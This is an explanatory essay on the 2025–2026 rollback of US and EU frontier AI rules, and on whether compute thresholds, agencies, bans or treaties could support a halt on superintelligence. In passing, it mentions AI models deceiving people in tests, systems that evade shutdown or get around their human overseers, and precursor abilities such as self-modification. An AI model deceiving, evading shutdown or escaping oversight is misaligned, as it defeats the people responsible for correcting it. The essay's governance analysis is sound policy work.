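# The rollback of frontier AI rules in 2025 and 2026 and whether existing law can support a halt

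## What a halt needs from law, and how laws are undone

In 2025 and 2026 the United States and the European Union cancelled, suspended or delayed some of their first laws on advanced artificial intelligence. President Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI. The US Commerce Department stopped enforcing a rule on exports of AI chips, and the EU postponed part of its AI Act. The Trump administration and members of Congress also tried to override state AI laws. Several of these rules concerned frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time.

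The rollback matters to people who want governments to go much further than any of these laws did and halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. They think superintelligence could end in human extinction. A halt would be an enforced stop to AI development that leads towards superintelligence. Existing AI would stay in use, as would narrow AI built for a single purpose. Some supporters think a halt could reuse the legal powers, duties, thresholds and institutions that today's rules provide.

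Whether they are right depends on a rule's durability and on whether it would help to halt frontier AI development. Durability is how well a rule keeps its legal force and practical effect when governments or majorities change, and a law could last for decades without preventing any training runs.

### What a halt needs

Some of the most detailed plans for a halt come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation whose staff think that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. MIRI's *Summary* of its work on AI governance proposes building an "off switch" before a halt, meaning the technical, legal and institutional machinery that would let humanity shut down dangerous AI projects. Governments could build the off switch without first agreeing to use it, and existing law might help them do so.

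In November 2025 members of MIRI's governance team went further and drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents the draft as an illustration and its numbers as best guesses. It is still the best concrete case to work from, because it shows what lawyers would have to write. A halt needs six things from law: a definition of the forbidden activity, a compute threshold, knowledge of who is training what, control of the chips, an agency with staff, and a power to stop a project.

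The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but no inspector can test for that. The treaty therefore presumes that any AI development that exceeds its limits without authorisation is an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

The treaty's main limit is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. The treaty bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer needs approval and must accept monitoring. Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train freely. Nobody may train an existing model further with more than 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. Developers have published the weights (the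 numbers that make up a trained model) of many of these, and no government can recall them.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a system can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so the treaty limits training compute instead. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, add that tests of a model's abilities miss dangers nobody thought to test for, whereas regulators can act on compute early. But a fixed compute limit weakens as algorithms improve. The MIRI drafters cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after about two years, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would allow models that needed 10^25 FLOP when the treaty was signed. The treaty therefore also restricts research into better algorithms and lets officials change the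 limit.

To enforce a threshold, an authority also needs to know who is training what. Under the draft, a government must report every run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts, give access to the code and training data, and provide an estimate of the total computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must each approve the run in writing.

Since reports can be false, the authority also needs to oversee the hardware. The treaty requires any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, Nvidia AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Governments have 120 days to submit a register of these clusters and must update it at least every 90 days. The figure of 16 follows from the treaty's compute thresholds. The drafters calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, where reporting begins, and two years to reach 10^24,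 where the ban begins. Someone with an undeclared cluster of that size could therefore pass the reporting threshold undetected, but a training run large enough to be banned would be impractical.

All this work needs permanent staff, so the draft creates a technical body with seven divisions, including chip tracking, research controls and legal compliance. The body is overseen by a council on which the United States and China each hold a veto. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can change the FLOP thresholds immediately, but the change lasts only thirty days unless the council agrees to it.

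The technical body can also order a pause to a training run or a whole class of runs when monitoring finds worrying capabilities. Member states must halt any run they discover above the limits. Al Ramiah and colleagues explain that the pieces are of little use separately because people ignore rules that nobody enforces, enforcement without checks invites cheating, and checks without clear rules have no standard to measure against.

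Little of this depends on new technology. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, graded the readiness of each measure that a halt might use. Compute thresholds, tracking of chip shipments, data-centre inspections and compulsory reports on capabilities all received the top grade, which means they face no technical obstacle. Chips that verify their own location or enforce limits on their own use received the lowest. Barnett and colleagues warn that most plans for a halt rely on at least one measure with the lowest grade. Still, much of what a legislature could order is ready now, so existing law is a natural place to start looking.

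### How far existing thresholds are from a ban

A halt and ordinary AI law overlap most clearly in compute thresholds. Biden's order required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. California used the same figure in its 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). According to the law firm Orrick's briefing *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), California's count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. The EU set a lower threshold in *Article 51*, as published by the European Commission, under which a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to be a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" and carries extra duties.

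| Rule | Line (FLOP) | Effect of crossing it | Multiple of MIRI's ban | Multiple of MIRI's reporting line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Duty to report to the US government | 100 | 10,000 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Duties of transparency and incident reporting | 100 | 10,000 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk, with extra duties | 10 | 1,000 |
| MIRI draft, upper line | 10^24 | Ban on the training run | 1 | 100 |
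| MIRI draft, lower line | 10^22 | Prior report, approval and monitoring | 0.01 | 1 |

The last column is the fairer comparison, because the American and European thresholds, like MIRI's lower one, trigger duties of disclosure and care rather than a ban. On that measure, the American threshold is ten thousand times too high. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, ninety times MIRI's limit for a legal run, and stay below the American threshold. The ratios are rough, since the rules count operations in slightly different ways. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, a factor of 100 equals a little over four years of progress.

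Changing an exponent takes one line of text, though. The larger difference, shown in the third column, is that no American or European rule in the table forbids training above its threshold.

### Four ways of undoing a rule

Revocation formally cancels an order or rule, so a later government that wants it back has to issue it again.

Non-enforcement means that an agency decides not to apply a rule that remains legally in force. The Commerce Department did this with its AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced models. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, found that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations a year after the department had told its staff to ignore it. The department could start applying the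 rule again with another instruction, at least until it formally rescinds it.

Postponement is an amendment that delays the date from which a legal duty applies. The duty then starts on the new date unless lawmakers act again. They may well do so, and a company that has seen one delay has some reason to expect another.

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. Floor preemption displaces only state rules weaker than the federal ones, while broader preemption displaces stricter ones too. A preempted statute normally stays on the state's books without effect, so if a bill preempted state laws only for a fixed term, they could take effect again when the term ended.

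### Legal instruments, from the easiest to undo to the hardest

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the federal government. In *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), Biden cited the authority that the Constitution and existing laws give to the president. The next president holds the same authority and can revoke the order with a signature on the first day in office, without a vote, notice or waiting period. Congress can also override an order by statute, and a court can strike it down.

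An agency regulation takes more work to undo, because an agency makes it under powers that Congress has granted by statute. To rescind one, the agency ordinarily publishes a proposal, invites public comment, and then issues a final rule with its reasons. Opponents can sue, and a court can restore the old rule if those reasons are poor. Congress has exempted export controls from most of these requirements, so a rule such as the AI Diffusion Rule is less secure than a typical regulation.

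Congress can also overturn agency rules itself. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, an agency must send each new rule to both chambers and to GAO before the rule can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to use a fast procedure to disapprove the rule, although the president must sign the resolution or Congress must override a veto. In the Diffusion Rule case, GAO concluded that a blanket policy of non-enforcement is also a rule under the Act, so the agency has to submit that to Congress too.

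A state legislature can repeal its own statute, usually with the governor's signature. Congress can preempt the statute, since the Constitution places valid federal law above state law, and courts can strike it down on constitutional grounds. The president's power to act alone is disputed. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). EPIC has the stronger argument about the president, because an executive order directs federal officials and cannot repeal a state's law. But an agency's regulations can displace state law where Congress has given the agency that power. The surest way to preempt state law is therefore a federal statute. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and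 Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

To repeal a federal statute, both chambers of Congress must pass a new one and the president must sign it, or two-thirds of each chamber must override a veto. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to end debate, so a narrow majority is rarely enough. Budget bills are the main exception, and a party with a slim majority will try to add other provisions to them. Even without repeal, a hostile administration can weaken a statute by leaving posts empty and not opening cases.

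An EU regulation binds companies directly in all 27 member states. Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose to amend one. The elected Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, must then both agree. The Council normally needs the support of 55 per cent of member states, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. A newly elected national government therefore cannot repeal a regulation on its own.

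The Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed part of the AI Act, went through each of these steps. The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025 (White & Case briefing, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council made its decision on 29 June (Council of the EU, 2026). The finished law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), took effect on 27 July, 250 days after the proposal and six days before the first of the duties it delayed would have begun to apply. Many institutions have to agree, but the process can be quick once they do, so whether an EU regulation belongs above a US federal statute is a close call.

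The Commission can also change one part of the AI Act, the 10^25 FLOP threshold, through a shorter process. It can adopt a delegated act itself, though Parliament or the Council can block it. Al Ramiah and colleagues favor this arrangement because a threshold has to keep up with better algorithms, but the Commission could also use the same power to raise the threshold.

Treaties are the hardest of these instruments to rewrite, because changing the text takes the consent of other states, but leaving one can be easier. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons lets a state withdraw on three months' notice, and North Korea, once a party, now has nuclear weapons. American presidents took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, each time on six months' notice and without a vote in Congress.

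Domestic law often holds a country to a treaty after political support for it fades. Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 US statute that implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention and the amendment of the Clean Air Act after the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances. A president who left either agreement would still need Congress to repeal the corresponding law.

### Timeline of the four cases

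- Executive Order 14110: Biden signs it on 30 October 2023, and Trump revokes it on 20 January 2025.
- AI Diffusion Rule: the Commerce Department publishes it on 15 January 2025, announces on 13 May 2025 that it will not enforce it, two days before companies have to comply, and on 12 May 2026 GAO finds it still legally in effect.
- EU Digital Omnibus: the Commission proposes it on 19 November 2025, and from 27 July 2026 it moves the main duties for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 and, for AI in regulated products, to 2 August 2028.
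- Federal preemption: the Senate votes 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, Trump signs an order against such laws on 11 December 2025, and the Obernolte–Trahan draft follows on 4 June 2026.

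## Whether to build a halt on existing law or on a dedicated ban

People who want a halt disagree about where to start. Some would build on the reporting duties, compute thresholds and agencies that governments already have, tightening the rules until they amount to a halt. Others want legislatures to ban superintelligence outright, because they doubt that laws written for other purposes will ever produce a halt. The rollback is a bigger problem for the first group, because their approach depends on existing law remaining in force.

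### The case for building on existing law

Much of the case for building on existing law is about speed. A government whose law already sets a training compute threshold can lower it with a short amendment. A government without such a law has to define its terms, set up an agency and hire people who understand training runs, and superintelligence might arrive before it finishes.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) is one of the fuller plans of this kind. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies. He wants governments to "close the gates" to superintelligence and also to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that is highly autonomous, general and capable all at once.

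In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre first proposes that developers report the computation behind every model above 10^25 FLOP, which governments could require "either by new legislation or under existing authority". Quarterly estimates would be enough at first, but later each model output would carry cryptographic proof of the computation behind it. Governments would also cap each model's total computation at 10^27 FLOP and limit how fast a model may run. The cap is a thousand times MIRI's limit and more than any developer had used when Aguirre wrote.

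Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* put these measures in order. The US government would first ask companies to stop any training run that might exceed the cap. Within about a year, an executive order or an existing agency would require developers to register runs above 10^25 FLOP and chipmakers to build in controls, so that a large cluster would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would then negotiate a treaty and found an agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites. Aguirre describes the reporting duty in Biden's order as a slightly weaker version of the registration step. Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* suggests that the chip controls could build on US export controls and the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories.

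Aguirre expects regulation to be slow, noting that the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to taking effect. The EU amended the Act in far less time, which supports the claim that changing a law is quicker than making one. He would therefore start with liability, since developers already have to pay for some of the harm they cause. Legislators could make developers of the most dangerous systems strictly liable, meaning they would pay even if they were not at fault. They could also let judges order a stop to training that endangers the public.

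The plan's weak point is that its first steps depend on the president. Aguirre published the essay on 5 March 2025, six weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order, and calls for a stronger order to replace it. A later president could revoke that order just as easily, and only the treaty would make the plan hard to undo.

MIRI's governance team wants a ban but thinks governments can approach one in stages. An appendix to the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lists work that could begin today, most of which requires staff and money rather than new prohibitions. Officials would find out where the world's AI chips are and how smugglers move them, and would keep export controls flexible as the technology changes. They would hire people to evaluate models, test inspections that use satellite images, and decide in advance which capabilities should trigger a response. American AI companies would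 brief officials privately on their newest models.

In a second appendix, Scher and colleagues describe, but do not recommend, a hypothetical scenario with six stages. The United States and China first issue a joint declaration and begin to track chips. They then exchange confidential yearly disclosures about their most consequential AI systems and warn each other before large training runs. In the third stage they negotiate the limits and test ways of verifying them, and in the fourth the treaty takes effect. The last two stages are for solving the safety problems and, eventually, building superintelligence safely. Scher and colleagues argue that past arms control developed in similar steps, and that stages let governments act before they have the political will for a full ban.

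The appendices give less support for building on domestic AI law than they might seem to, because the early stages are mostly diplomacy and intelligence work. Domestic law comes in at the second stage, because a government cannot warn a rival about a company's training run unless the company has told it first. Biden's order required companies to give that kind of notice.

Better evidence comes from the American states, which have been copying one another and the rest of the world. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared nine sets of rules and pledges on frontier AI, including six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice and the promises AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. It found four duties in all nine. Developers must write a safety framework, assess the risks of their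 models, take steps to reduce those risks, and publish at least part of the framework. A legislator who wanted a stricter law could start from work that the largest companies already do.

California and New York each considered requiring developers to hire outside evaluators but dropped the idea before their bills became law. Illinois then approved a bill, SB 315, that requires outside evaluation.

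But CSIS also found that the most demanding bills failed, while modest ones that resembled existing company practice became law. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, contained a duty to shut models down fully if they crossed certain risk thresholds. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes this duty. SB 1047 also placed duties on companies that supply computing power, whereas the laws that California and New York later passed cover only developers. A shutdown duty and duties on compute suppliers would be more useful for a halt than anything the states did agree on.

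### Whether laws create their own defenders

People who would build on existing law also expect it to become harder to repeal as it ages. This has a basis in policy feedback theory, a branch of political science that studies how a policy changes the politics around it. Paul Pierson set out the main mechanisms in *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993). People who gain money, jobs or access to officials from a policy organise to keep them. People also come to see the policy as normal and expect the government to continue it.

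Pierson applied the idea to Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher in *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994). Both came to power wanting to shrink the welfare state, and both mostly failed with the largest programmes. Cuts hurt pensioners and patients, who noticed at once, while each taxpayer gained little. Thatcher's government did cut one large programme, an earnings-related state pension, in 1986. It had begun only in 1978, and few people yet depended on it.

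Eric Patashnik showed in *Reforms at Risk* (2008), a study of what happened to major American reforms after Congress passed them, that a reform can erode even when many people stand to benefit from it. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks in exchange for lower rates, but Congress added new ones over the following years. Taxpayers in general gained from a simple code, but no organised group had much reason to defend it. The airline deregulation of 1978 lasted. Congress abolished the agency that had set fares and routes, and the airlines spent heavily on new networks that made sense only without it. Patashnik concluded that a reform tends to last when it breaks up the institutions that could reverse it and when companies invest on the assumption that it will stay.

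AI rules are weak by these standards. No one receives an income from California's SB 53 that they would fight to keep. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, three months later, so both are newer than the pension was when Thatcher cut it. Any benefit to the public comes from preventing disasters, and people seldom organise to defend that kind of benefit.

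Some groups do have a stake in the existing rules, though. Companies have hired staff to write safety frameworks, and evaluators sell them tests. A developer that already pays for this work has a reason to want its rivals to pay for it too. In June 2026 OpenAI published a policy blueprint under which Congress would write the state frontier laws into federal law and then preempt the states. The blueprint is good evidence that a leading developer accepts the existing rules, but not that it would accept a halt. Depending on how Congress drafted the preemption, the states might also lose the power to pass stricter laws.

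The blueprint also points to a problem with relying on policy feedback, which is that the groups a law creates defend that law and may not want a stricter one. A firm that audits frontier models would lose most of its business if nobody could train them. Companies that accept transparency rules may do so partly because the rules leave them free to build. If so, moderate laws could become more secure over time without making a halt more likely, and could even create some of the opposition to one.

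But a ban could gain defenders of its own. Aguirre expects that under a compute cap companies would move their money into smaller, more specialised systems, which he thinks could still support an enormous industry. If they did, they would be in the position of the airlines after 1978. They would have built their businesses around the cap, and a rival's much larger general model would threaten them. Chipmakers would still lose sales and would have plenty of money to lobby with, so a cap would probably be most at risk in its first few years.

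### The case for a dedicated ban

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, thinks indirect rules are aimed at the wrong thing. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, an essay for the organisation, Leahy and Alfour write that policies which "do not directly target ASI [artificial superintelligence] will predictably fail at addressing these risks".

Leahy and Alfour give the example of a proposed ban on new data centres in the United States. They argue that AI companies want superintelligence, and data centres are only a means to it. Under such a ban, companies could spend the money on better algorithms and run them in the data centres they already own. They could also build in the United Arab Emirates or elsewhere, and Chinese companies would carry on regardless. To show what better methods can do, Leahy and Alfour cite an estimate that training GPT-2,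 an early OpenAI language model, may once have cost about $43,000, and that training an equivalent now costs about $73. Some of that fall must come from cheaper hardware. Either way, companies would train stronger models every year with a fixed stock of data centres.

The essay's reasoning about data centres applies at least as well to transparency laws, which it does not discuss. A company can publish a careful safety framework, report every incident on time, and still build superintelligence. This is an objection to what such laws do, so it would hold even if no government repealed one.

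Leahy and Alfour would time restrictions on superintelligence differently from those on its "precursors", such as chips and today's most capable models. They think any country should ban superintelligence without waiting for others, since a system that nobody can control threatens the country that builds it. Precursors have military, scientific and commercial uses, so a country that gave them up alone would weaken itself. Leahy and Alfour would therefore restrict precursors only through international agreements that take effect once enough countries have joined.

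ControlAI has also drafted a law, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in the UK Parliament in 2026, as the law firm Pinsent Masons reported in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The bill covers AI that could seriously damage British security because it can get around or overpower the human authorities responsible for it. Developers of such AI could face large fines or prison, and the government would have to seek an international agreement to ban it worldwide. The proposal is a private member's bill without government backing, and such bills very rarely become law.

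The definition usefully describes what people fear. But a court would have to decide what a system can do, which is the problem MIRI's compute limits are meant to avoid. The bill would also monitor and curb precursors within Britain. This is hard to reconcile with the essay's warning against restricting precursors unilaterally, unless the British restrictions are mild or wait for other countries.

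### The Sanders–Casar bill

The most prominent proposal for a dedicated ban is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the United States. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and released it on 23 September. Sanders compared AI development to driving towards a cliff, where easing off the accelerator is not enough and "you hit the brakes" (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

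The bill would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a system counts as superintelligence if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. A system also counts if it could plan and carry out actions to disempower humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. The second definition is close to the one in MIRI's draft treaty. The first is much broader than the usual meaning of superintelligence because it includes systems that only match human performance. A prosecutor could argue that some models already on sale do so.

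Alongside the ban, the bill would immediately pause work on advanced AI, meaning systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. The pause would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. After that, Stan reports, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Companies would have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

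Casar told reporters that the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call. These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to change their own functions. Stan describes the last of these more mildly, as a warning sign for officials. The difference matters because researchers have already caught existing models deceiving people in tests, and an outright ban on that ability could take those models off the market.

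People who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their lifecycle, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as evading shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence.

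The sponsors present the bill partly as a way to hold companies to their own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, points out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each said they would stop or pause development if their models outgrew their safeguards. The argument is that a company that meant its promise should not object to a law requiring it to do the same thing.

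It is unclear whether Sanders and Casar have formally introduced the bill. Stan wrote that they had, but Roll Call, on the day of the release, said that they had unveiled it and called it "as-yet unnumbered". A bill gets its number when a member files it. Either way, its prospects are poor. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had failed to agree on much milder AI rules. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027. It does have support from some employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach".

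### How a ban could come undone

One objection is that a ban is also a statute. Congress could repeal the Sanders–Casar Act like any other, and a president could decline to enforce it.

A dedicated ban can go unenforced, as the TikTok ban did. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that barred app stores from carrying TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Trump took office three days later, ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it and renewed the order several times. Apple and Google had removed the app but put it back after the attorney general assured them that they would not face penalties. The law had large majorities from both parties, a single target and fines of up to $5,000 per user, yet Americans kept using TikTok for most of 2025.

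Criminal penalties might hold up a little better. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring federal charges, so an executive who broke the ban under a friendly president could stand trial under the next. But the friendly president could also issue pardons.

The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill has an unusual protection against neglect, because an administration that left posts in the new department empty would prolong the pause, at least on paper. A president who opposed the pause would do better to fill the department quickly with sympathetic officials, have them write lenient rules and let the pause end.

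A treaty is harder for one government to undo, and Scher and colleagues designed theirs to resist gradual weakening. Amendments need the consensus of the treaty's council, so neither the United States nor China could loosen the treaty alone in response to complaints from its companies. Either country could also block a stricter amendment. Other countries may suggest changes, but the council need not adopt them. All members would meet every three years to review how the treaty was working.

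Leaving would also be difficult. The treaty has no end date, and a country may withdraw only if it judges that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. It must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During those months it must help the other members confirm that it will not be able to build dangerous AI after it leaves. This includes sending its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips to places the council approves, or disabling them permanently. Scher and colleagues say this goes beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties.

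A country that has left the agreement can still face what the draft calls protective actions. Other members may start with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage its AI projects, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The drafters cite the UN sanctions imposed on North Korea in 2006, after it had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear weapon, but admit that those sanctions did not stop North Korea.

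The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, between the United States and the Soviet Union, is a harder case, and it appears in their own footnotes. It too had no end date and allowed withdrawal only over extraordinary events that endangered a country's supreme interests. The United States still left in 2019, blaming Russian violations, and in 2025 Russia announced that it would no longer observe the treaty's limits either.

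A country that left the INF Treaty was free to build the missiles again, whereas one that left MIRI's draft treaty would be obliged to give up its chips. That duty would be least effective against a government that withdraws in order to race for superintelligence. Such a government has every reason to keep its chips, and if it has nuclear weapons, other countries may not dare to take them. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters that would let either permanently shut down the other's chips. New chips could also need approval from several countries to keep running. A departing government could not avoid these controls just by refusing to cooperate, but it might find a technical way around them, and the chips would need security features that do not exist yet.

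Under the INF Treaty, the two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles in the first three years, and the United States stayed in for three decades. Scher and colleagues think a halt might need to last for decades, so a treaty that lasted as long as this one could be enough. The INF Treaty failed after the United States complained about a Russian missile that came after inspections had ended in 2001. MIRI's draft keeps inspectors in place for as long as the treaty lasts, which would make a similar dispute easier to settle.

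A dedicated ban passed as a national statute has about the same legal protection as any other statute, but a ban made by treaty can be much stronger, provided its exit terms work against the countries most able to ignore them.

### Where the two views part

The two sides' methods are more alike than their slogans. The Sanders–Casar bill relies on a compute threshold, an agency and export controls, all of which already exist somewhere, and its threshold of 10^25 operations is the same as the EU's. Aguirre ultimately wants a firm prohibition. He says he would also endorse *A Narrow Path*, a more centralised prohibition plan by ControlAI founder Andrea Miotti and colleagues, but thinks it would require even more political will than his own plan.

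The two sides disagree partly about how the political will for a halt develops. Supporters of building on existing law think that officials and voters get used to controlling AI by doing a little of it. Supporters of a dedicated ban think people have to hear that superintelligence could kill them, and that they won't hear this in a debate about reporting deadlines. Pierson's work offers some support to both. People do learn from policies what is normal, but a transparency law may lead them to see training ever larger models as normal as long as developers file the required reports.

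The proposals also differ on timing. MIRI's stages and Aguirre's phased reporting need years. If superintelligence is only a few years away, a plan that imposes no real limit until the fourth of six stages may come too late, and so may a ban that cannot pass until public opinion changes.

Supporters of a ban also disagree about whether the United States should act alone. Sanders and Casar would pause American development at once and seek agreements with other countries afterwards. Leahy and Alfour would accept a national ban on superintelligence but object to unilateral limits on its precursors, and a pause at 10^25 operations looks like such a limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese halt without worldwide enforcement would probably gain a couple of years. On those figures,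 a unilateral pause is useful mainly if governments use the six months to negotiate.

A modest rule can shape later laws even after a government cancels it. CSIS notes that the American state bills took their compute thresholds from Biden's executive order, including bills that became law after Trump had revoked it. A dedicated ban that never passes leaves no inspectors, registers or case law, though the campaign for it may change what politicians are willing to discuss.

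## The case for withdrawing, delaying or overriding the rules

Officials gave a different main reason for each rollback. Trump thought Biden's order held American companies back in a race with China. His Commerce Department objected that the chip rule demoted friendly countries. The European Commission said companies did not yet have a way to show they complied with the AI Act, and the White House complained that each of the fifty states could write its own AI rules. Most of these objections concern how a particular rule worked, and someone could accept them and still want a halt. The argument about China, however, counts against almost any limit that China does not share.

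### Innovation and the race with China

Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He described the policies he was removing as "barriers to American AI innovation" and made it national policy to keep and extend America's "global AI dominance". On this view, the United States leads because of its free markets and research institutions, and its lead supports its prosperity and security. A rule that slows American developers would therefore harm the country's prosperity and security, in addition to imposing compliance costs on the developers.

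The argument also has a safety version, in which the leading country can use some of its lead to take precautions and has more say over any international rules, whereas a country that falls behind has neither advantage. Trump came close to saying this in September 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said that AI companies should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had agreed. When a reporter asked Trump about it the next day, he said that "whoever wins AI wins" and suggested that winning would help with the risks, according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reported that two weeks later he compared the warnings to hoaxes and said the country would not be "putting on brakes".

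His statements in November were less consistent. He told CBS that he did not mind guardrails and might work with Democrats on them, but that rules must not leave America in "a deep second position" behind China (Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026)). Ten days later, at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen, he said AI had some bad elements that needed careful management. He then added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026)). He now calls all AI "super intelligence", so his opposition covers ordinary AI rules as well as a halt. Both statements leave room for safeguards that cost American companies little, but not for a halt by the United States alone.

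The argument is a weak reason for revoking Biden's order. In his own order, Trump did not identify any duty that had slowed a developer down. Biden's reporting rule did not require companies to get permission before starting a training run. Trump also told CBS that China had no such restrictions, which is wrong. Since 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register before offering many chatbots to the public, although those rules are mostly about political content.

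The administration has not always acted as if the race with China came first. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell certain advanced chips to China and began to judge each application separately (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Nvidia argues that such sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. They may, but they also give those developers more computing power, which is much of what the race is about.

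The strength of the argument against a halt depends on which countries join. If the United States stopped alone, Chinese companies would probably catch up within months. A halt that both countries joined and could verify would not hand China the lead, so opponents would have to argue that China would refuse or cheat. In September Trump said he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" at his meeting with President Xi Jinping and that China felt the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But in Shenzhen, Xi called for cooperation on safety and for AI to stay under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). A day later, News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump also wanted the two countries to cooperate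 on safety rules. Such statements are easy to make, and neither leader has proposed a halt, but they make it harder to treat a Chinese refusal as certain.

Most of the disagreement over China is about how likely it is that superintelligence can be controlled. If Leahy and Alfour are right that uncontrollable AI threatens its own builders, a country gains nothing by winning the race, and the race is a reason to negotiate quickly. But if superintelligence turns out to be controllable, the country that stopped will have given up an enormous advantage.

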